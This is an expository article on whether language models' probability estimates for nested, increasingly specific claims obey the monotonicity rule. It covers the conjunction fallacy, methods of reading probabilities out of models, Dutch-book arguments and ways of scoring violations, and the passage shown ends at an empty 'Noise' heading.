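# Do language models' probability estimates fall as claims become more specific?

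## What entailment requires of a probability

Large language models will put a probability on almost any claim if asked, and people use them to judge how likely a natural disaster is, or a change in their own lives. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) suggest that users may trust such forecasts because they assume the model has a coherent world model, meaning an internal representation of how things stand that could be used to answer many different questions. Nobody can check that assumption from a single number. A 40% chance of a hurricane in Florida next year might be based on something like the state's storm record, or it might just be a number that sounds plausible in that sentence.

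An observer can learn more from two probabilities than from one if the claims are logically related. If one claim can be true only when another is also true, the first cannot be more probable than the second. An observer can check an answer against this rule without knowing anything about the subject. The question here is whether the probabilities that language models report follow the rule as claims become more specific.

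### The rule and its derivation

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Claim A entails claim B when B is true in every situation where A is true. For example, "Linda owns a spaniel" entails "Linda owns a dog". A nested chain is a list of claims in which each is more specific than the one before and entails it.

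We can divide the ways things could turn out into possibilities, exactly one of which must hold. Any claim is true in some of these possibilities and false in the rest. The standard norm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism, requires that credences in the possibilities are never negative, that they sum to 1, and that the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

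Now suppose that A entails B. The possibilities in which B is true fall into two groups: those in which A is true too, and those in which B is true without A. Adding up the groups gives

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B). That is the monotonicity rule.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the extension rule and consider it the most fundamental qualitative law of probability. It holds whether or not the events are independent. It also holds in rival theories of belief, such as possibility theory, that drop the addition step used above, so someone who doubts that credences should add up still has reason to accept it.

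Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning 1 minus its probability, never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the theorem. With a single premise A and conclusion B, the theorem reduces to the monotonicity rule. With more premises, the guarantee weakens. If two premises each have probability 0.9, the conclusion's probability can be as low as 0.8. This weakening doesn't affect a nested chain, because each claim on its own entails the one before.

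The specific claim must get a lower probability than the general one when the leftover term, P(B and not A), is positive, and the same probability when it is zero. The term is zero if the claims entail each other, so that no cases are left over, or if the leftover cases carry no credence. For an example of the second kind, suppose a coin's bias is unknown and credence is spread evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. The credence in any interval is then its length, and the credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 is zero. "The bias is at least 0.5" and "the bias is above 0.5" therefore both get 0.5, although the latter is more specific. Some philosophers would rule this out with a norm called Regularity, which requires a credence above zero for every logically consistent claim, but that norm is contested, partly because of this example. Language models may also produce ties simply by rounding to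 whole percentages. A tie does not break the rule, which is violated only when the more specific claim receives the higher probability.

### A chain of hurricanes

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. Suppose a user asks a model about four claims and gets these answers.

| Claim | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| A hurricane makes landfall in the United States in 2027. | 0.85 |
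| A hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 2027. | 0.40 |
| A major hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 2027. | 0.46 |
| A major hurricane makes landfall in Florida in September 2027. | 0.12 |

A major hurricane is one of Category 3 or above on the five-step wind scale. Each claim entails the one above it. The drop from 0.85 to 0.40 leaves a probability of 0.45 for a year in which hurricanes strike the country but miss Florida, which is a possible opinion. The drop from 0.46 to 0.12 leaves 0.34 for a year in which major hurricanes reach Florida, but not in September. However, the answer rises from 0.40 for "a hurricane in Florida" to 0.46 for "a major hurricane in Florida". With those two numbers, the equation gives a probability of minus 0.06 that Florida gets a hurricane but no major one.

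The violation does not show whether 0.40 is too low or 0.46 is too high. If the third claim were about Texas, there would be no violation, because a hurricane in Texas does not entail one in Florida.

Researchers apply the same inequality to a model's confidence in its own answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two-step questions with easier versions that supply the result of the first step. Anyone who can answer the full question correctly can also answer the easier one, so confidence in the easier one should be at least as high. The paper describes the reverse ordering as a direct contradiction for anyone who accepts that success on the full question includes success on the easier one. A respondent who fails to see that A entails B has made a mistake about meaning or fact and may have no wider trouble with probability, but that explanation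 is unlikely for "major hurricane" and "hurricane".

### Why detail can make a claim sound more likely

People break the rule too, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in the best-known demonstration. They gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a short description of a fictitious woman named Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had a philosophy degree. As a student she had cared about discrimination and social justice and had gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then marked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Overall, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The order of the two statements made no difference. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is now called the conjunction fallacy.

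The sketch of Linda fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding feminism to the statement makes it describe her better, even though it is true in fewer cases. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below both of its parts. So the added detail misled people only when it matched something they had just read, and the word "and" did not mislead them by itself.

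The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they broke no rule. To prevent that reading, the experimenters had another 119 students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. They then reworded the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of a further 75 students still got it wrong. When offered a $10 bet on one statement or the other, 56% of 60 students picked the conjunction. Given the lower figures, misreading may explain some of the original result, but hardly all of it. The cause is still disputed. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, attribute the error to random noise in otherwise sound judgment, while Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability*,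 defend the common answer as reasonable for someone unsure what kind of situation Linda is in.

A choice between two statements shows which one a person ranks higher, but not by how much. This has limited the human evidence. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed 4,080 articles that cited the 1983 paper up to 2016 and found only 37 that properly reported the estimates for A, for B and for the two together.

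Tversky and Kahneman did collect numbers in one study that comes close to the hurricane chain. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates for the probabilities of events in the following year. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the others judged an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll. The geometric mean estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood. Professional forecasters showed the same pattern at a congress in Istanbul that July. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, and another put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. It suggests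 that people judged the scenario in front of them without considering the wider event that included it.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that plausibility does not follow the direction of entailment. For example, "a baby fits in a shoebox" sounds plausible and "a person fits in a shoebox" doesn't, even though every baby is a person. The text that language models learn from also gives a skewed record of what happens, because writers leave out the obvious. For example, "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a collection of documents than "a person breathing". Major hurricanes approaching Florida presumably also get more news coverage than weak ones that knock over some fences, so a system that tracked how natural a sentence sounds could easily rate the major hurricane as more likely.

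### Two hypotheses about the model

Two hypotheses could explain the model's hurricane answers. The first is that the model derives them from a single view of what might happen in 2027, so its probability for a Florida hurricane already includes the major ones. The second is that it scores each sentence separately for how well it fits a familiar story, with nothing to keep the scores consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) draws a similar distinction in examining whether a model's probabilities attach to events or only to their descriptions. If they attach only to descriptions, two wordings of the same event could get different numbers, and the model's answers would satisfy the monotonicity rule only by chance.

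Such luck may be common. Adding "in September" to the hurricane claim makes it narrower and probably also a little less like a headline, so both hypotheses predict a lower number. The same is true of most dull or odd details. If the added details never made the story better, even a long run of chains with no violations is weak evidence for a single underlying view. The most informative chains are those, like Linda's, in which the added detail narrows the event but improves the story.

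The truth could also lie between these hypotheses. A model might have consistent underlying estimates but report them with random error. Or it might score each sentence independently when given one at a time, but apply the entailment rule when the prompt presents them together.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

The monotonicity rule is one part of coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. Coherence is easy to confuse with calibration and accuracy. Someone in a desert who gives 0.3 to rain tomorrow and 0.7 to no rain is coherent, even though 0.3 is probably much too high. Forecasts are calibrated if events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, a forecaster's 0.3 forecasts are calibrated if it rains on three of every ten days that received them. Accuracy is how close a forecast is to the truth, with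 true claims counted as 1 and false ones as 0. If it rains, a forecast of 0.9 is more accurate than one of 0.3.

A forecaster can be coherent, calibrated or informative without being all three. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is coherent and calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Answers of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to the hurricane questions would satisfy the monotonicity rule and still be far too low. A calibration check pools answers from many unrelated questions, so it can miss a pair in which the more specific claim is rated 0.46 and the more general one 0.40. The forecaster could still appear calibrated if 46% of all claims rated 0.46 and 40% of those rated 0.40 came true.

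A violation does reduce accuracy. Replacing 0.40 and 0.46 with 0.43 for both claims brings the pair closer to the truth (by total squared distance) whether Florida gets no hurricane, only weaker ones or a major one. The original answers could therefore have been improved before anyone knew the weather. Andrews and Sarkar stress that a test of coherence needs no outcomes, so researchers can run it on forecasts that have not yet resolved.

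The older way to show what is wrong with incoherent credences is a Dutch book, a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti later called credences "coherent" if no such book can be made against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual assumption that a person with credence q in a claim will buy or sell, for q times $100, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Suppose a user adopts the model's hurricane answers as their own credences. A bookmaker sells them a ticket on a major hurricane in Florida for $46 and buys a ticket on any hurricane there from them for $40.

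| Florida in 2027 | Major-hurricane ticket, bought for $46 | Any-hurricane ticket, sold for $40 | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurricane | −$46 | +$40 | −$6 |
| Hurricanes, none of them major | −$46 | −$60 | −$106 |
| A major hurricane | +$54 | −$60 | −$6 |

The user loses at least $6 in every case. If the model had given 0.30 for the major hurricane, the same two bets would have made the user $10 in two of the three cases. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a loss.

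The argument works even if nobody loses money. The user could refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker who took the opposite side of both tickets would hand over a certain profit. The bets show a fault in the prices, since the ticket that pays in more cases is the cheaper one. Andrews and Sarkar measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them.

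## How a probability is read out of a model

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These are probabilities of text, so they don't include the single probability per claim that the hurricane table gave. The probability of the sentence "A major hurricane makes landfall in Florida" depends largely on how often people write such sentences. A sentence's probability also shrinks as the sentence gets longer, so it would fall along most chains regardless of what the model had learned about hurricanes.

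To get a probability for the claim itself, a researcher has to ask the model about the claim and turn the response into a number. A procedure for doing this is called a readout. Two readouts can give different numbers for the same model and claim, and a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether a chain breaks the monotonicity rule. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) takes up the separate question of whether any of these numbers is a credence that also guides what the model does.

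### A written number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability and take the number it writes, such as "40%", which is called a verbalized probability. This works with any model that can write, and it is how an ordinary user would get a probability.

Models use few different numbers when they rate their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, but only 79% of those were right. The models still favored round numbers on odd scales, such as 0 to 73. A scale from 0 to 20 made every model's ratings slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

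Models' probabilities for claims bunch up too, like the ratings they give their own answers. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how probable a further statement about it was. Single estimates clustered at the two ends of the scale. Jhang then asked for five candidate estimates with weights and averaged them. This reduced the share of answers at the ends by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points in all 15 configurations tested, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the averaged estimates could also respond less to new information, by almost 14 points in the worst case.

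Rounding by itself cannot create a violation, because it can turn a difference into a tie but never reverses the order of two numbers. If a model's estimates were 0.41 for any Florida hurricane and 0.42 for a major one, it would write 40% for both, which would hide the violation. Rounding can also hide small drops in the right direction, and a model that has already written 0% for the general claim cannot give a lower number for the specific one. Coarse numbers can create violations when a model's answers vary. If it sometimes writes 40% and sometimes 45% for the same claim, two claims that it rates alike can come out five points apart in the wrong order.

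### The probability of "yes"

A researcher with access to a model's output layer doesn't need it to write a number. The prompt can be "Will a hurricane make landfall in Florida in 2027? Answer yes or no", and the researcher then looks up how probable each answer word is as the next token. Suppose "Yes" and "yes" together get 0.32, and "No" and "no" get 0.48. The remaining 0.20 is on other openings, such as "It" or "Based". Dividing by the total for the answer words gives

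0.32 / (0.32 + 0.48) = 0.40.

This is the renormalized token probability, and the division matters for nested chains. Suppose a more specific question makes the model more likely to open with a caveat, so that "yes" gets 0.24 and "no" gets 0.36. The raw probability of "yes" has fallen from 0.32 to 0.24, which seems to follow the monotonicity rule, but the share of "yes" in the combined probability of the two answers is still 0.40. Renormalizing corrects for this, but it assumes that the answers with caveats would have split between yes and no in the same ratio as the plain ones. That assumption is untested if the readout stops at the first token.

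Token probabilities don't cluster at round numbers, but they measure how likely a model is to begin its answer with "yes", which can depend on a general tendency to use or avoid that word as well as on the claim. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested written one-word answers from five models on legal texts. Some prompts offered two neutral options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and others put the same question in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

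The direction of the lean is less clear. In the neutral prompts, the option that meant "yes" came first, so a habit of picking the first option could have produced the same shift. Braun's counts allow a more direct check. Llama-3.1-8B got 3,394 English questions in each form. It said "yes" 2,279 times when asked whether it agreed with a statement and 2,004 times when asked whether it disagreed. If its answers were consistent, those counts would add up to 3,394. They add up to 4,283, so the model leans towards "yes" on this comparison, as do three of the other four models. Yes/no wording evidently changes the answers, but the direction may depend on the comparison.

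If a model's lean toward one answer is equally strong for every claim, it shifts all the probabilities in a chain of increasingly specific claims in the same direction and preserves their order. A researcher can detect this lean by asking about a claim and its negation, because the two probabilities no longer sum to 1. If the lean varies with the wording, it can change the order of the probabilities in the chain.

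A token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence for five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probability. This changed the gap in calibration error between the two readouts by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which readout was better calibrated. Most of the effect came from the instructions, so a fair test of a chain needs the same instructions for every claim.

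Many researchers cannot use token probabilities because the service they rely on does not return them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among these services. The practical options are to ask the model to state a probability or to sample its answers repeatedly.

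### An average over possible numbers

When a model writes "40", it usually could have written something else. A third readout uses those alternatives. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, weight each number that the model might have written by the probability of its token:

estimate = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where nᵢ is a possible number and pᵢ is its token probability. If a model gives 0.5 to "40", 0.2 each to "35" and "45", and 0.1 to "60", the estimate is 42%, whereas its most likely written answer is 40%.

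On four classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different confidence values per task, while the weighted average took at least 630. Their method works on separate digits and averages the two as if they were independent. They use this shortcut because the probabilities of the second digit depend on the first, and the services they had in mind return probabilities only for the digits that the model actually wrote.

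They consider this reasonable because the tens digit dominates the result, but the estimate can still be off by several points. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 39 or 40, so the correct average is 39.5. The average of the tens digits contributes 35. The units digit then adds 0 if the model writes 40, giving an estimate of 35, or 9 if it writes 39, giving 44. Such errors might not matter when ranking thousands of classifications, but the nine-point gap between these estimates is larger than the six-point violation in the hurricane chain. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training a model to answer with a single special token for each band of probability, and averaging over those tokens.

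It is unclear whether averaging makes forecasts more accurate. Soru and Marshall report a Brier score of 0.186 for their system, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The improvement may have little to do with averaging, because their system also searched the news and applied a correction learned from past forecasts, and the test had only 72 forecasts.

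### The share of "yes" answers

Researchers can also ask a model the same yes/no question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. If 4 out of 10 runs return "yes", the estimate is 0.40. When the answers are single words and the sampling settings are standard, this share approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows, so it has the same biases and takes more compute. If the model reasons before answering, the share instead averages over the different lines of reasoning it follows.

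A probability estimated from ten runs can only be a multiple of 0.1, and it is strongly affected by chance. Suppose a model says "yes" to a general claim 40% of the time and to a more specific one 30% of the time, so the general claim correctly has the higher probability. With ten runs each, the specific claim will still get more "yes" answers in nearly a quarter of tests.

More runs would fix that problem but not a deeper one. A sensible forecaster who thinks a Florida hurricane is 40% likely will say "no" every time if the only options are yes and no. The share of "yes" answers would then be 0 for this claim and for every more specific claim in the chain. This readout may therefore measure how firmly a model settles on one answer, and give little information about its credence.

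Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared verbalized probabilities with repeated yes-or-no answers on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Five models forecast 100 events. In one arm, the models wrote a probability for each event. In another, they answered yes or no ten times, and in a variant of that arm they also gave each answer a confidence score, which served as its weight. The table shows the Brier scores.

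| Model | Written probability | Share of "yes" in 10 runs | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.205 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.214 |

The written probability did better for every model. The plain share was barely better than always answering 50%, and for Llama 4 Scout it was worse. Yang and colleagues blame the coarse steps of 0.1, but using only ten runs cannot explain the whole gap. If the underlying chance of a "yes" is p, counting ten answers adds p(1 − p)/10 to the expected Brier score, which is at most 0.025, while the smallest gap in the table is 0.052. The rest probably comes from all-or-nothing answers, which would also explain why confidence weights recover much of the loss. Calibration results were more mixed,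 with the plain share slightly beating the written probability for two of the models.

The same experiment suggests that written forecasts are fairly robust to the prompt. Making the prompt shorter or longer, or having another model rewrite it, changed the Brier scores by about 0.01 at most. These scores are averages over many events, so individual probabilities could have moved in both directions. Yang and colleagues also asked for the probability of "no", subtracted it from 1 and averaged the result with the original answer. This improved calibration for four of the five models, and Yang and colleagues interpreted the improvement as a sign of overconfidence in "yes".

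### A choice between two claims

A researcher can ask only which of two claims is more probable, as Tversky and Kahneman did in the Linda problem, without asking for numbers. Wang and colleagues use such comparisons, with known answers, to check and train models that give numerical estimates.

Nested claims are awkward to present as a choice. In "Is a hurricane in Florida more likely, or a major hurricane in Florida?", the first option can be misread as a weaker storm, the same kind of misreading as with "bank teller". The order of the options may also affect the answer, so researchers should ask the question in both orders. The token probabilities of the two options are not credences in the two claims, because they sum to 1 after renormalizing, but both claims are true if a major hurricane hits Florida.

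### Separate and joint elicitation

A forced choice always shows the model both claims. With the other readouts, the researcher can use separate elicitation, where each claim gets its own session, or joint elicitation, where one prompt asks about several claims.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* collects probabilities both in separate chats and within a single chat. Separate chats test whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the answers. A single chat tests the weaker hypothesis that the model keeps its numbers consistent within one context. Inconsistencies were common across chats and much rarer within one.

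In a joint session, the text "Florida: 0.40" is already in the context when the model produces its number for a major hurricane. The model can satisfy the rule from the entailment between the two claims alone, by writing a number below 0.40, without using any knowledge of hurricanes. In separate sessions, the second answer cannot depend on the first, so any agreement has to come from what the model learned in training or from the wording of the questions. A violation in a joint session is more striking, because the context contained all the information needed to avoid it.

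In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave six models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere, either one location at a time or all locations in one response. Answers given together formed smoother, more self-consistent curves, but they fitted the given points and the stated type of curve less well, and early errors probably carried over into later answers. Warning the models that the points did not determine the curve made answers given separately more varied where the curve was uncertain, but had much less effect on answers given together.

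The models' answers also formed coherent curves more often than one might expect, given that each answer was produced independently. So models can be consistent across sessions, at least when a strong default, such as a familiar curve shape, influences all the answers in the same way. The experiments used no written reasoning and included older models such as GPT-4o, so they may understate what current models can do.

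Some designs are intermediate. Andrews and Sarkar compare questions about one event with prompts that cover an event and its complement, and with prompts that cover all 14 events in a set. They doubt that ordinary users would ask for forecasts on a whole set at once.

Even in separate sessions, a model that reasons before answering may bring up the wider event on its own. This is acceptable if the aim is to test the model as people use it. Web search is a bigger problem, because the model may find different articles in the two sessions and give different answers as a result. A researcher therefore needs to switch search off or supply the same articles each time.

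### Two readouts of one model

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, provide the clearest evidence of how much of a model's apparent incoherence comes from the readout, because they put identical questions to the same language model with two readouts. The model was Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off. They also tested Jev, a typed-decision model. Such a model takes a text and a question with fixed answers, such as yes and no, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. The company TypeSafe introduced Jev in September 2026 and describes it as trained for calibrated decisions.

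The test used 160 items. In 100 of them, the task was to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to say whether passages from a medical study support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it was true that the label applied, that it did not apply, and that one of the other two applied. For each item, they also asked which label was right. They sent each question separately, along with the definitions of all three labels.

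The probability that a label applies and the probability that it doesn't should sum to 1, and Li and colleagues checked this on 480 pairs. They also checked monotonicity. If the label is "contradiction", it is not "entailment", so the first claim should never get a higher probability than the second.

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
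| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Monotonicity checks violated by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | not reported |

Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions. By token probability, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. On average it gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. When it wrote numbers instead, it was more likely to accept both statements. Because the direction of the error changed with the readout, at least part of the incoherence comes from the way of asking. The written numbers were also coarse, with only eight different values in 960 answers, 70% of which were 0.95 or 0.05.

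Missing probability mass does not explain the low token probabilities. The answer words typically held about 97% of the mass, and leaving out the pairs where they held less than 80% hardly changed the result. The word "not" does not explain them either, because Qwen gave even lower probabilities when the question named the other two labels instead of negating the first.

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its average error was still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Most of the excess came from rating single labels too high. Its three probabilities for an item's labels summed to 1.14 on average. Jev's errors were concentrated where it was uncertain, while Qwen's token probabilities were about as incoherent when Qwen was confident as when it was uncertain. Putting all ten questions about an item in one request made no difference to Jev's negation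 error, although this seems to help models that write their answers one after another.

This was an easy version of the monotonicity test, which helps explain why the figures look mild next to the negation errors. With three labels, coherent probabilities average 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for the claim that a given rival label is wrong. Qwen's token probabilities were too low for both, at about 0.24 and 0.50 (for the "not" wording), but the average gap of 0.26 still keeps most pairs in the right order. Claims that are closer in probability, such as "a hurricane in Florida" and "a major hurricane in Florida", leave much less room for error.

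Li and colleagues tested one language model, without reasoning, on two kinds of text. They note that GPT-5 handled claims and their negations almost perfectly in another study. They also used only one wording for each type of question. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average. That is nearly as large as its negation error of 0.064, so some of its apparent logical errors may come from sensitivity to phrasing.

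## How violations along a chain are counted

The answers in the hurricane chain, from the most general claim to the most specific, were 0.85, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.12. The violation is the rise from 0.40 for any Florida hurricane to 0.46 for a major one. To compare models, researchers have to score chains like this. The published scoring methods give different results for this chain, which fails a strict count but passes a test that allows for small errors.

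### The share of pairs in order

The simplest method is to count. Yang and colleagues do this on Prophet Arena with a measure that they call the logical chain score. A chain of n claims has n − 1 pairs of neighbors, and a pair is in order if the more specific claim's probability is no higher than the more general one's:

score = (pairs in order) / (n − 1).

Two of the three pairs in the hurricane chain are in order, so the chain scores 2/3. Yang and colleagues average the scores of all the chains in an event, such as a set of questions about different bitcoin price levels, and then average over events.

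Random numbers would put each pair in the right order half the time, so guessing scores about 0.5. A model can also have a high average and still violate the order in many chains. If it averages 0.9 on chains of four claims, as many as 30% of those chains could contain a violation.

The score compares only neighboring claims, so it doesn't always show how far a violation extends. The answers 0.40, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 also score 2/3, although all three later claims got a higher probability than the first. Counting all six pairs separates the two chains, because 5/6 are in order in the hurricane chain and 3/6 in this one.

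An earlier measure also uses the whole order. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked models to predict quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record in each of five future years. They computed the rank correlation ρ between the predictions and the years, and scored the violation as (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a complete reversal. They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. The hurricane chain has a correlation of 0.8 with the correct order, so its violation is 0.1.

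None of these measures depends on the size of a reversal, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.84.

### The shortfall

The size of a violation is the amount by which the general claim's probability falls short of the specific one's:

shortfall = max(0, specific − general).

The Florida pair has a shortfall of 0.06 and the other two pairs have none. The total and the maximum are therefore both 0.06, but the average over the chain is 0.02, so a researcher has to say which of these a reported figure is.

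The "max" keeps a big drop in one place from cancelling a reversal elsewhere. Without it, the differences along a chain would add up to the last answer minus the first, here 0.12 − 0.85 = −0.73, whatever the answers in between.

### The guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. The bettor chooses a stake for each claim, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, with sizes that add up to at most 1. A stake b on a claim with stated probability p returns b(1 − p) if the claim is true and −bp if it is false. Finding the stakes that maximize the bettor's lowest possible total profit is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

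For the hurricane chain, the best plan is the earlier Dutch book, which stakes half a unit on a Florida hurricane at 0.40 and half a unit against a major one at 0.46. This guarantees a profit of 0.03 per unit staked, equivalent to the earlier $6 on two $100 tickets.

Suppose someone corrects the answers until they are coherent, while keeping the largest single correction as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this largest correction equals the guaranteed profit. Here both Florida answers move by 0.03, to 0.43.

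For a nested chain, the guaranteed profit is therefore half of the largest shortfall between any two claims, whether or not they are neighbors. The number of violations makes no difference, so a long chain with five separate six-point reversals can score 0.03, the same as a chain with one. Adding claims to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores for different models are comparable only if the models answered the same questions. Unlike the simpler measures, the method works for any set of logically related claims, including claims with their negations and outcomes that exclude each other.

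### The logarithmic measure

At fixed prices, a bettor with a Dutch book could repeat the bets forever, so any measure of profit needs a limit. Andrews and Sarkar limit the stakes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a hypothetical market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a claim's price from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the claim is true and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false, using natural logarithms. The score is again the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

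Their appendix gives a formula for pairs of paraphrases but computes entailments numerically. A formula for entailments can be derived in a few steps. Let a be the probability of the specific claim and b that of the general one, with a > b. Suppose the trader moves both prices to the same value p. There are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Trader's profit |
|---|---|
| Both claims true | 2 log p − log(ab) |
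| Both claims false | 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)(1 − b)) |
| Only the general claim true | log p + log(1 − p) − log(b(1 − a)) |

Raising p increases the profit when both claims are true and reduces it when both are false, so the best guarantee comes from making those two profits equal. This gives

p = √(ab) / (√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))),

and putting this value back into either profit gives

score = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

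This p lies between b and a, so the trader earns more than the guaranteed amount if only the general claim is true, and that outcome does not lower the guarantee. Choosing two different prices would not raise it, because no pair of prices yields more than this amount both when the two claims are true and when they are false.

This is the same formula that Paleka and colleagues give for paraphrases, because the smallest correction to a violated pair makes the two probabilities equal. In their worked example, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the common price is 0.555, and the profit is 0.095. The formula above gives the same price and profit.

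For the Florida pair, the two square roots, 0.4290 and 0.5692, add up to 0.9982, so the score is 0.0037. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the score is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to two outcomes that should sum to 1. The hurricane chain therefore passes their test. For probabilities near 0.43, a reversal has to reach about ten percentage points to fail.

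Violations of the same size get very different scores in different parts of the scale. The table compares the hurricane chain with two pairs that each have a five-point violation.

| Measure | Hurricane chain | 0.06 against 0.01 | 0.55 against 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neighboring pairs in order | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
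| Logarithmic measure | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.0025 |

The logarithmic score is almost nine times higher when a model gives the specific claim 6% and the general one 1% than when it gives them 55% and 50%, and only the first pair fails the test. Paleka and colleagues wanted this difference. If the claims are about a specific disaster and the wider category, the first pair rates the narrow event six times as likely as the event that includes it, while the second rates it only 10% more likely. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Someone pricing insurance against rare events should care about the ratio, but someone buying tickets that pay $100 loses $5 in either case.

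The logarithmic score also falls quickly as violations get smaller, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the shortfall. A one-point reversal near 50% scores only about 0.0001. Its average therefore depends mostly on a few large violations, while a strict count can depend mostly on many tiny ones.

### Noise

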